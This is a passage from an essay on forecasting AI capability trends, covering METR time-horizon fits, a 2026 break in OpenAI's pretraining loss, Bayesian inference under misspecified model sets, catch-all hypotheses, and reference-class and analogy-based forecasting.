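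Ge and colleagues did not aim to make a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their curve failed, but that is weaker evidence against sigmoids in general. Refitting a sigmoid to the newer data will give a later inflection and a higher ceiling.

### The scale and the human times

All these fits take METR's horizons as given and model how they change over time. Nguyen and Fithian instead examined how the horizons are estimated from AI successes and failures. METR's usual method assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Using results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a flexible curve, the same for every AI, and fitted its shape to the results.

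They compared the two by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Their estimates beat the straight-line version on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because task difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, a closer match than the horizons they estimated. METR's straight line may therefore be a trend in ability, with human time only a label on the axis. None of these estimates uses the AIs' release dates, so the method did not build in the exponential trend.

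The current tasks take humans up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty relates to human time beyond that. Even if AI ability keeps rising at a constant rate, the chart of time horizons could therefore take different shapes. If 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 30-hour tasks, the horizon will jump quickly from 30 hours to 100, and the chart will look superexponential. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon will appear to level off.

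The definition of the success rate also matters. Moss distinguishes the 80% horizon on tasks of typical difficulty for their length from the 80% horizon on tasks picked at random. The second is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. On the linear trend, the 80% horizon reaches a month in February 2029 by the first definition and in October 2030 by the second. This 20-month difference is twice the gap between the linear and quadratic trends at 50% success.

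Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the second definition than Moss had thought. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's two definitions gave about 110 minutes and 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR suggested that Moss's lower figure comes partly from treating estimated human times as if they were measured, since inaccurate estimates make tasks of the same length look more varied in difficulty than they are.

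Those estimates matter most for the longest tasks, the ones that could distinguish the curves. In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but the number of those with human timings fell from six to five. The same statistician recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a timing, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the timing. If the estimates for tasks over eight hours were all double the true times, the leading systems would seem to gain an extra doubling as they entered that range, and a steady exponential would appear to accelerate.

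ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty about how long tasks take people widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time hardly changes in either check. Telling an exponential from a superexponential is harder because it depends on small changes in the slope over time. METR's January 2026 update lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. METR attributes such changes mainly to the revised task set and random noise and, to a lesser extent, to new testing software.

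The data also contain fewer independent observations than test runs. METR runs each AI on a task several times. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so repeated runs add little new information.

### The speed-ups of 2024 and late 2025

A sudden change of pace should be easier to detect than a slight bend. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this remark was based on only six data points. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tested for a break by comparing one straight line with two joined lines, and a commenter raised the familiar objection that an extra parameter can always improve the fit.

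Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this objection by scoring forecasts. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each data set and predicted the later part, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the error over the following six months. They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which an AI has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

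The first three had sped up compared with a single straight line since 2023. Across them, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning systems, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for other systems. Reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a break in the trend might not show up.

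This is good evidence that something changed in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It is much weaker evidence about the shape of growth since then. On each measure, several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two straight lines, and Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. The test also covered only six months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts three years ahead. A forecaster in 2023 could not have used the curve that predicted best, because it relies on a distinction between two kinds of system, and that distinction became important only in late 2024.

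*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blog thread running since 2024, breaks the ECI trend down by company. OpenAI's systems started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and for a while they were the frontier. Anthropic's systems showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Because each company sped up once, the two doublings do not combine into a fourfold speedup at the frontier.

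The choice of growth curve depends on why Anthropic sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the speed-up with access to internal information. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If so, better AI speeds up AI development, and a superexponential is a natural choice. But nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In that case, the pace stepped up once, and a straight line at the new slope is the better guess.

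dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos systems arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fits the public data well. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump with no change in slope. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### The break in pretraining loss

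In November 2026, OpenAI published a series of measurements that bends much more sharply than any of the capability indices. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a system learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the system gave to each next piece of unseen text, so a lower loss means better prediction.

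*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI systems since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen data from OpenAI's own code. In a fit with two straight lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, shows a matching break in 2026. One reason is that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which an AI practices tasks and training reinforces what works. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026) stresses the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and publishes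 Anthropic's loss curve.

This explains how capability can rise while loss stands still, but it doesn't explain why, in 2026, the loss fell quickly and the trend in the indices did not change. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an answer in a METR research note on 5 December, summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. They suggest that AIs also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as to work through a problem. Improvements in that skill raise benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes, and OpenAI's systems have varied in how much of their progress came from this skill and how much from lower loss. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and the note had less review than METR's reports.

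Suppose an index is the sum of two parts, one from falling loss and one from better use of outputs, and falling loss supplied a tenth of its growth before 2026. After a sevenfold speed-up, falling loss alone supplies seven tenths of the old growth. For the index to stay on its line, the contribution from better use of outputs has to drop from nine tenths to three tenths at about the same time. If falling loss had supplied more than a seventh of the growth, the index would have bent upward even if the other part had stopped growing. The explanation therefore requires the two changes to offset each other fairly exactly, unless a given drop in loss now adds less to the index than it used to, or the indices are too noisy to show a bend after nine months.

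The break in the loss may also be less dramatic than it looks. Techkoll reports a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how METR draws the trend. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss was almost the same for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4, nearly three years earlier, so the comparison is with an unusually flat period. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had already been falling. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of unseen data.

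gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less exciting explanation for the fall. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the new slope reflects a backlog and will flatten when the backlog runs out. If AI-assisted research is behind it, the slope could steepen further. Nine months of data fit both.

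### How much of the forecast is the prior

We can use Moss's table to measure how much the choice of curve matters. Suppose three forecasters accept all of Moss's estimates and differ only in their credence in the four trends. If we treat each interval as a bell curve, their forecasts are as follows.

| Credence in linear / quadratic / power law / saturating | One-month horizon by the end of 2028 | 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 |
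|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 71% | 39% |
| 60% / 10% / 10% / 20% | 70% | 16% |
| 10% / 40% / 40% / 10% | 88% | 63% |

All three forecasters have seen the same data. Their forecasts are within 18 percentage points of one another for the one-month horizon but range from 16% to 63% for the 125-year horizon.

With equal credence in the linear, quadratic and power-law trends, and none in the saturating one, differences between the trends account for about 47% of the variance in the date of the one-month horizon and 62% for the 125-year horizon. Uncertainty about the trends' parameters accounts for the rest. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow because they treat human times as exact, and wider intervals would lower both percentages. Including the saturating trend would raise them, because it almost never reaches either horizon.

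These forecasters would need strong new evidence to reach similar probabilities. Suppose a set of measurements favored the quadratic and the power law over the other two trends by 3 to 1, with everything else in the table unchanged. The second forecaster's probability of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 would rise from 16% to 34%, and the third's from 63% to 72%, which would still leave them 38 points apart.

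## When the true growth process is not in the set

The calculations so far assumed that one of the listed growth models was right. A model set is misspecified if it does not contain the process that generates the data, and in practice most sets are. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write that however many models they think of, there are always others they had not thought of and cannot rule out in advance. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal the omission, because the rule only divides credence among the models on the list.

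### Certainty about a model that missed

In the three-model example, the time horizon starts at 5 hours and is measured again six months later. Suppose the second measurement is 40 hours instead of 12, an increase of log₂(40/5) = 3 doublings. The priors and the measurement error of 0.5 doublings are the same as before.

| Model | Predicted doublings | Miss, in standard deviations | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
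|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (7-month doubling) | 0.857 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.00008 | 1.5% |
| B (4-month doubling) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.0089 | 98% |
| C (levelling off) | 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.0000004 | under 0.01% |

If B were right, a measurement this high would occur about once in 740 tries. B still ends up with about 98% of the credence, because A and C fit the measurement even worse. B had only 41% after the 12-hour measurement, which it predicted well.

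The resulting forecast is poor. B's curve does not reach 40 hours until month 12, so a forecaster who is 98% sure of B expects no growth over the next six months.

More data of the same kind would only increase the forecaster's confidence in B. The relevant quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model M is from the process q that generates the data:

D(q ‖ M) = E_q[ log q(y) − log p(y | M) ]

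The divergence is the average logarithmic score a forecaster loses per observation by using M instead of the truth. For two normal distributions with equal variance, it equals the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. If the true growth is 3 doublings in six months, the divergence is 9.2 for A, 4.5 for B and 14.6 for C.

Gelman and Shalizi give an approximation for what happens after n observations. Before rescaling so that the weights add up to one, it is

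weight of M ≈ prior of M × exp(−n · (D(q ‖ M) − D_min))

where D_min is the smallest divergence on the list. Each independent measurement of 3 doublings therefore multiplies the odds of B over A by about e^4.7, or 108. After three of them the odds are about 760,000 to 1, and B's prediction is as wrong as it was at the start.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the parameter values closest to the truth in this sense. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much more flexible models. Berk also found that there may be several such values and that the posterior need not converge at all.

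Suppose the true growth is 1.18 doublings, midway between A and B. The two models are then equally wrong, and the log odds between them drift up and down at random. After 100 measurements, the forecaster has about an 82% chance of being at least 95% certain of one model. Noise determines which one, and later measurements can reverse the result.

The closest model is also closest only for the data collected so far. The curve that best fits horizons up to 2026 may be far from the best fit for horizons in 2029.

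### When the posterior misses even the closest model

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, built a case in which Bayesian averaging did not settle on the best model in the set, even with a lot of data. They generated outcomes equal to 0.1 times the sum of four input variables, plus noise. The set contained 51 regression models with 0 to 50 variables, so the four-variable model had the right formula. Every model assumed the noise was equally large everywhere.

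That assumption was false. For about half of the observations, chosen by coin toss, the inputs and the outcome were exactly zero, with no noise. The rest had twice the usual noise variance, which kept the average variance the same. The noiseless points look harmless because they lie exactly on the correct line.

Bayesian averaging performed excellently in a comparison run where the noise really was constant. When the data included the noiseless points, it put most of its weight on increasingly complex models as data came in, and its predictions were poor and overconfident. It recovered at very large sample sizes, but more slowly when the list of models went up to 100 variables. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited list, though they have not proved this for their regression models.

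This happened because a mixture of bad models can have a better logarithmic score than the best single model. Each model on the list has the same noise everywhere, but a mixture can be very confident at zero and less confident elsewhere, which suits these data. Bayes' rule favors the better score even though the mixture's average prediction away from zero is wrong. After about 90 observations, the mixture led the best single model by a margin that would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰ if the models and priors had been right. A forecaster who tracked both scores would have had strong evidence that the models or priors were wrong.

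Leave-one-out scores do not reliably solve this problem. In a longer version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that cross-validation also had serious problems with these data. In one variant, it worked when they scored predictions by squared error but failed with the logarithmic score, which leave-one-out weights use.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen", but they also cite several real data sets on which their remedy clearly beat standard Bayesian inference. A set of growth models that assumes the same error size for all horizons makes a similar mistake, because METR's longest horizons are much less certain than its shorter ones. There is little risk of this failure with three fixed curves. The risk is greater with a list of models that have one, two, three or more sigmoids, because such a list also contains increasingly complex models.

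### Learning more slowly

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M)^η · P(M)

Statisticians call a likelihood raised to the power η a tempered likelihood. At η = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, at η = 0.5 each observation counts as half an observation, and at η = 0 the forecaster learns nothing.

The right η depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald and van Ommen estimate it from the data with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate η, the method predicts every observation from the earlier ones and adds up the losses, then selects the η with the smallest total. It scores the models separately and takes the weighted average of their losses, instead of scoring the mixture, so bad models gain no advantage from being mixed. In their experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayesian inference when the models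 were wrong and nearly as well when they were right. Estimating η by ordinary Bayesian methods did not slow the learning enough.

In the 40-hour example, however, tempering makes the forecast worse. With η = 0.5, B's posterior falls from 98% to 86% and A's rises to 14%. With η = 0.2, the posteriors are 57% for B, 38% for A and 5% for C. Tempering moves credence to models that predicted less growth than B did. At η = 0.5, the probability of a horizon above 1,000 hours in year three falls from 98% to 86%, although the measurement was far above every prediction.

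Tempering worked in the regression experiment because the list contained the right formula and only the noise was wrong. In their *Supplementary material*, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that tempering cannot fix every problem with misspecified models. It is more useful to AI forecasters when their measurements share errors. If, for example, METR's human times for long tasks are all too high, ten horizons based on those tasks contain less information than ten independent ones, and an η below 1 keeps the forecaster from counting the same error ten times.

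### A catch-all hypothesis

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed reserving some prior probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed models is right. To update it, the forecaster has to specify how probable the data are if the catch-all is true. Suppose the catch-all gets a prior of 5% and spreads its probability evenly over measurements from 0 to 6 doublings, a density of 1/6 per doubling. The priors of A, B and C each shrink by 5% so that the total stays at 1.

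After the 40-hour measurement, the catch-all's prior times its likelihood is 0.05 × 0.167 = 0.0083. The same product for the three models together is 0.95 × 0.0027 = 0.0026. The catch-all's posterior is therefore 0.0083 / (0.0083 + 0.0026), or about 76%.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After 12 hours | After 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47.5% | 54% | 0.4% |
| B | 28.5% | 40% | 23% |
| C | 19% | 5% | under 0.001% |
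| Catch-all | 5% | 1.6% | 76% |

If the measurement is 12 hours, the catch-all hardly matters, because the three listed models predicted that result much better than an even spread does. The catch-all becomes more probable than the three models combined once the measurement exceeds about 35 hours.

Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, prove a general version of this point. A forecaster can safely leave out improbable or unknown theories only if it is certain that none of them explains the data, or if at least one listed theory gives the data a reasonably high probability. In one of their examples, an urn holds 10¹⁵ balls. There is a 50% chance that all but one are labeled A, a 25% chance that all but one are labeled B, and so on through the alphabet. In each of these cases, the remaining ball is labeled Z. The last theory, that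 every ball is labeled Z, has a prior of about 15 in a billion. Drawing a Z makes that theory almost certain and lowers credence in the A theory from 50% to about 3 in 100 million. A forecaster who had dropped the Z theory as negligible would still give the A theory 50%.

Fitelson and Thomason know exactly how probable a Z is under each theory, but nobody knows how probable a 40-hour horizon is under theories that nobody has thought of. The philosopher John Earman discussed this difficulty at length. The even spread from 0 to 6 doublings is a choice, and the catch-all's posterior depends on it. With a spread from 0 to 12, the posterior is 62% instead of 76%. With the original spread and a prior of 1%, it is 38%. If the measurement error is 0.93 doublings, as METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies, B missed by only 1.6 standard deviations and the catch-all rises to only 15%. Gelman and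 Shalizi also warn that adding "none of the above" can change the whole posterior, so it is not a small technical fix.

Even with well-chosen numbers, the catch-all does not provide a forecast. It gives the forecaster reason to distrust A, B and C, but the next step depends on why they failed. Here are four explanations of the 40-hour result, with the horizon each implies three years from the start.

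| Explanation | Horizon in year three |
|---|---|
| B is right and the measurement was far too high | 2,560 hours |
| A one-time jump to 40 hours, then B's 4-month doubling time | 7,240 hours |
| A lasting change to a 2-month doubling time | 1.3 million hours |
| A jump to a ceiling of 40 hours | 40 hours |

The last three fit the measurement perfectly. The catch-all's 76% covers all of them and many others, without any division among them.

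### Checking the set without an alternative

A predictive check also tests whether the list as a whole has failed, but it needs neither a catch-all nor a rival model. The forecaster checks whether the actual data look like the data the models would normally produce. The statistician George Box compared the data with predictions made before seeing them. In the example, the original mixture of A, B and C gave a 31% chance of a measurement of 12 hours or more, so that result is unremarkable. The chance of a measurement of 40 hours or more was about 1 in 2,400, so a result that high is a good reason to stop using the mixture.

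Gelman and Shalizi build on Box's work but simulate from the models after fitting them. They pick a feature T of the data, such as the largest jump between successive systems, and calculate

Pr( T(y_rep) > T(y) | y )

where y is the actual data and y_rep is a simulated data set of the same size. A value near zero means that the fitted model would rarely produce a feature so extreme.

This version can miss problems because the fitted model has already adapted to the data. For example, model F from the earlier section assumes exponential growth at an unknown rate from 0 to 3 doublings in six months. Before the 40-hour measurement, F gives a result that high about a 7% chance. After fitting, its simulated measurements are that high 25% of the time, so the check doesn't reveal a problem. Statisticians disagree about whether such checks are sensitive enough, but Gelman and Shalizi point out that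 those in the debate agree the checks make it possible to reject a model without having an alternative. Similarly, physicists around 1900 could see that Newtonian physics had serious problems before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

A good check also shows how the model is wrong. Gelman studied how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures, using a standard model in which redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount. A graph showed that the lines for redistricted and other states were not parallel. A revised model showed that redistricting mainly brought the bias closer to zero, whichever party it had favored. Gelman and Shalizi therefore prefer expanding a model to averaging over a fixed list. A forecaster following their advice would replace A and B with a single model that allows any doubling time and perhaps a one-time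 jump, although one measurement could not show how much of the growth came from each.

With enough data, any simplified model will fail some check, so the forecaster should test the features that matter for the forecast. Passing a check is good evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably have failed it. An exponential and a sigmoid with a distant ceiling will both pass checks on past horizons, even though they give very different forecasts for 2030. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that the philosophy behind this approach is underdeveloped.

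### When a new model comes to mind

Suppose the failed check leads the forecaster to think of model D, exponential growth with a 2-month doubling time. Bayes' rule does not determine how much credence D should get, because D had no prior. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories.

Earman discussed a procedure called shaving off, which gives the new model part of the catch-all's prior. If D gets 1 of the catch-all's original 5 percentage points, its posterior after the 40-hour measurement is 46%. If D gets 0.1 points, its posterior is 7%. The forecaster has to pick this prior after seeing the data that suggested D, and D fits those data perfectly because the forecaster designed it to.

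The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for the old hypotheses. When people become aware of new possibilities, the ratios between their credences in the old ones should stay the same:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Here P is credence before the new idea and P⁺ is credence after it. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, a moviegoer thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, then realizes it might be a drama and not just a thriller or a comedy. German should still be twice as likely as French. For the growth models, the rule keeps B 65 times as probable as A when D is added to the list. It does not determine how much credence D should get.

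Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new idea can change the odds between the old ones. This can easily happen in AI forecasting. Suppose a forecaster without a catch-all has seen the 40-hour result and gives B odds of 65 to 1 over A. The forecaster then realizes that the test tasks may have leaked into the AI's training data. Say the prior chance of a leak was 5%, whichever growth model is right, and that with a leak every result from 0 to 6 doublings is equally likely. Recalculating from the original priors gives 39% for A, 46% for B and 15% for C. The odds of B over A fall to about 1.2 to 1, because the only strong evidence for B was a measurement that is now suspect.

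The probability of a leak is 76%, the same as for the catch-all, because both calculations use the same numbers. If the growth models are wrong, the forecaster needs a new model, but if the measurement is wrong, the old models are about as credible as they were before that measurement. A forecaster who thinks of a new possibility should therefore recalculate from the original priors with all the data, instead of scaling down the latest credences.

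Philosophers have not settled on a general rule. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani and proposes first revising the set of possibilities, then extending credences to it. De Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, disputes Steele and Stefánsson's assumption that the propositions people have credences in should depend on what they are aware of. Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. Such people can assign a credence to a surprise they cannot describe, much like a forecaster with a catch-all.

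### Ranges instead of one mixture

A forecaster who cannot justify a single prior for the catch-all can use a set of probability distributions, update each one by Bayes' rule, and report the range of results. Philosophers call these imprecise credences. With a prior between 1% and 20%, the catch-all's posterior is between 0.3% and 7% after the 12-hour measurement, so the forecaster can trust the list. After the 40-hour measurement, the posterior is between 38% and 94%, which is too high for the forecaster to trust the list.

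The same method shows how much of a forecast depends on the unlisted models. With the catch-all's prior back at 5%, the probability that the horizon exceeds 1,000 hours in year three is lowest if the horizon exceeds that level under none of the unlisted models, and highest if it does so under all of them.

| Measurement | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 40% | 42% |
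| 40 hours | 23% | over 99% |

Without the catch-all, the forecaster would have reported 98% after the 40-hour measurement. The range is less useful for planning, but reporting it is more honest because the only model behind the 98% had just missed by three standard deviations. In a related argument about quantities that the data cannot determine, Gelman and Shalizi doubt that adding a prior solves the problem and think that reporting bounds fits better with scientific norms.

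Ranges also have drawbacks. If the catch-all's prior can be anything from 0% to 100%, so can its posterior, whatever the data, and the forecaster never learns anything. The forecaster therefore has to defend the limits of the range, which can be as hard as defending a single prior. A range also has no single logarithmic score, so its accuracy is hard to compare with that of an ordinary forecast. Someone deciding whether to build a data center still needs a rule for acting on "between 23% and 99%", because a cautious planner and a hopeful one could use the same range to justify opposite decisions.

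### The chance that the argument is flawed

The catch-all covers growth models that are missing from the list, but a forecast can also fail because of a programming error or a false assumption about what the test measures. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula that covers all such failures. If X is the event and S means that the argument behind the forecast is sound, then

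P(X) = P(X | S) · P(S) + P(X | not S) · P(not S)

A published estimate gives only P(X | S), the probability of X if the argument behind the estimate is sound, because no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed. Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

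Such flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher.

To estimate P(S), they split it into three parts:

P(S) = P(T) · P(M | T) · P(C)

T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model built on it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. T was false when Lord Kelvin estimated in the 1890s, from the flow of heat, that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies more heat. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, T was true but M was false. The model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. C was false in 1999,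 when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

For an AI forecast, the theory might be that capability is a single quantity that grows smoothly. The model might be exponential growth with a given measurement error, and the calculation would be the code that fits it. Parameter uncertainty doesn't account for errors in any of these three, and structural uncertainty over a fixed list of models accounts for only some of the possible errors in the model.

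The correction matters more for extreme forecasts. After the 12-hour measurement, the original three-model mixture gives a 41% chance of a horizon above 1,000 hours in year three. If there is a 5% chance that the whole argument is flawed, the corrected probability is between 39% and 44%, whatever the probability would be under a flawed argument. But the same mixture gives about a 1 in 58,000 chance of a horizon above 10,000 hours. If a flawed argument would leave a 10% chance of such a horizon, the corrected probability is about 0.5%, nearly 300 times higher. Forecasters should therefore be most skeptical of a growth model when it assigns a probability close to 0 or 1.

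Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flaw in an argument could just as easily mean the event is less probable than estimated. They agree that it could for moderate probabilities, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. By the same reasoning, allowing for flaws lowers a probability very close to 100%. Nobody can eliminate the chance of a flaw, but a second, independent argument can make it matter much less. If two arguments each have an independent 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. Two growth curves fitted to METR's horizons are not independent, because an error in the human times would affect both. An argument based on how other technologies developed would not share that error.

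## Forecasting from analogies and reference classes

Analogy-based forecasting needs only past cases and their outcomes, so a forecaster can use it without knowing the form of the growth process. But the forecaster has to decide which cases are relevant and how much weight to give each one.

### Reference class forecasting

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the basic method in 1979. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, divides it into three steps. The forecaster first picks a class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its members are comparable with the new project. The second step is to collect their outcomes and find the distribution. The third is to place the new project in that distribution, which in practice means moving the initial guess toward the class average and widening the interval around it to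 match the spread of the class.

Kahneman illustrated the method with a story about a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members' estimates of the time they needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others took seven to ten years, and rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished after eight years. The expert had known about the other teams but ignored them when making the first estimate.

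In 2004, the UK Department for Transport adopted the method for large projects. For roads, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used the cost overruns of 172 completed projects. In 80% of them, the overrun was 32% or less, so planners who want an 80% chance of staying within budget must add 32% to their estimate. For a 50% chance, they add 15%. For rail, the additions are 57% and 40% respectively. Planners don't have to predict what will go wrong on a particular road, because the past overruns already include the effects of earlier problems.

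The forecaster may still adjust for the case at hand. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller addition only if the managers have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the projects in the class. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) also requires clear and reliable evidence for any departure from the class. The rule must be strict because most managers believe their own project is better than average, and the method was designed to remove this optimism.

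AI is much harder to forecast this way than a road, because nobody has a list of 172 technologies that closely resemble it. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the past.

### Structured analogies

When close precedents are scarce, people often stop at the first one that supports their view. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004 working paper; journal version 2007) gives the example of an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved it after comparing the site only with the British port of Milford Haven. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996, a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

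Green and Armstrong's remedy has five steps. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, then rates how similar each one is to the situation and notes which outcome it suggests. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast using a rule chosen beforehand.

To test the method, the researchers described eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts so that experts would not recognize them, and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts simply chose an outcome. Others used structured analogies, and their forecast was, by rule, the outcome of the analogy they had rated most similar to the conflict.

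| Source of the forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Unaided experts | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 38% |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 56% |
| Experts with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The gain from 32% to 46% is encouraging, but eight conflicts are a small sample, and the researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Experts who could think of several analogies may also have been more knowledgeable or careful, so asking other experts for longer lists might not make them as accurate. Neither experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues helped.

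The rule also did slightly better than the experts who supplied the analogies. After completing the exercise, experts made their own forecasts, and 42% were correct. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time and the rule 45%. This supports letting a rule make the final forecast, at least for conflicts with a short list of possible outcomes. The experiment did not test forecasting a growth rate, which is a different task.

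### Weighting cases by similarity

Green and Armstrong's rule uses only the closest analogy, apart from ties. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, give a formula that uses every case but gives more weight to similar ones. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

P(outcome) = Σⱼ sⱼ · yⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 if past case j had the outcome and 0 if it did not, and sⱼ is how similar case j is to the present one. If all cases are equally similar, the formula gives the ordinary frequency. If only identical cases have any weight, it gives the frequency among those, but there may be none.

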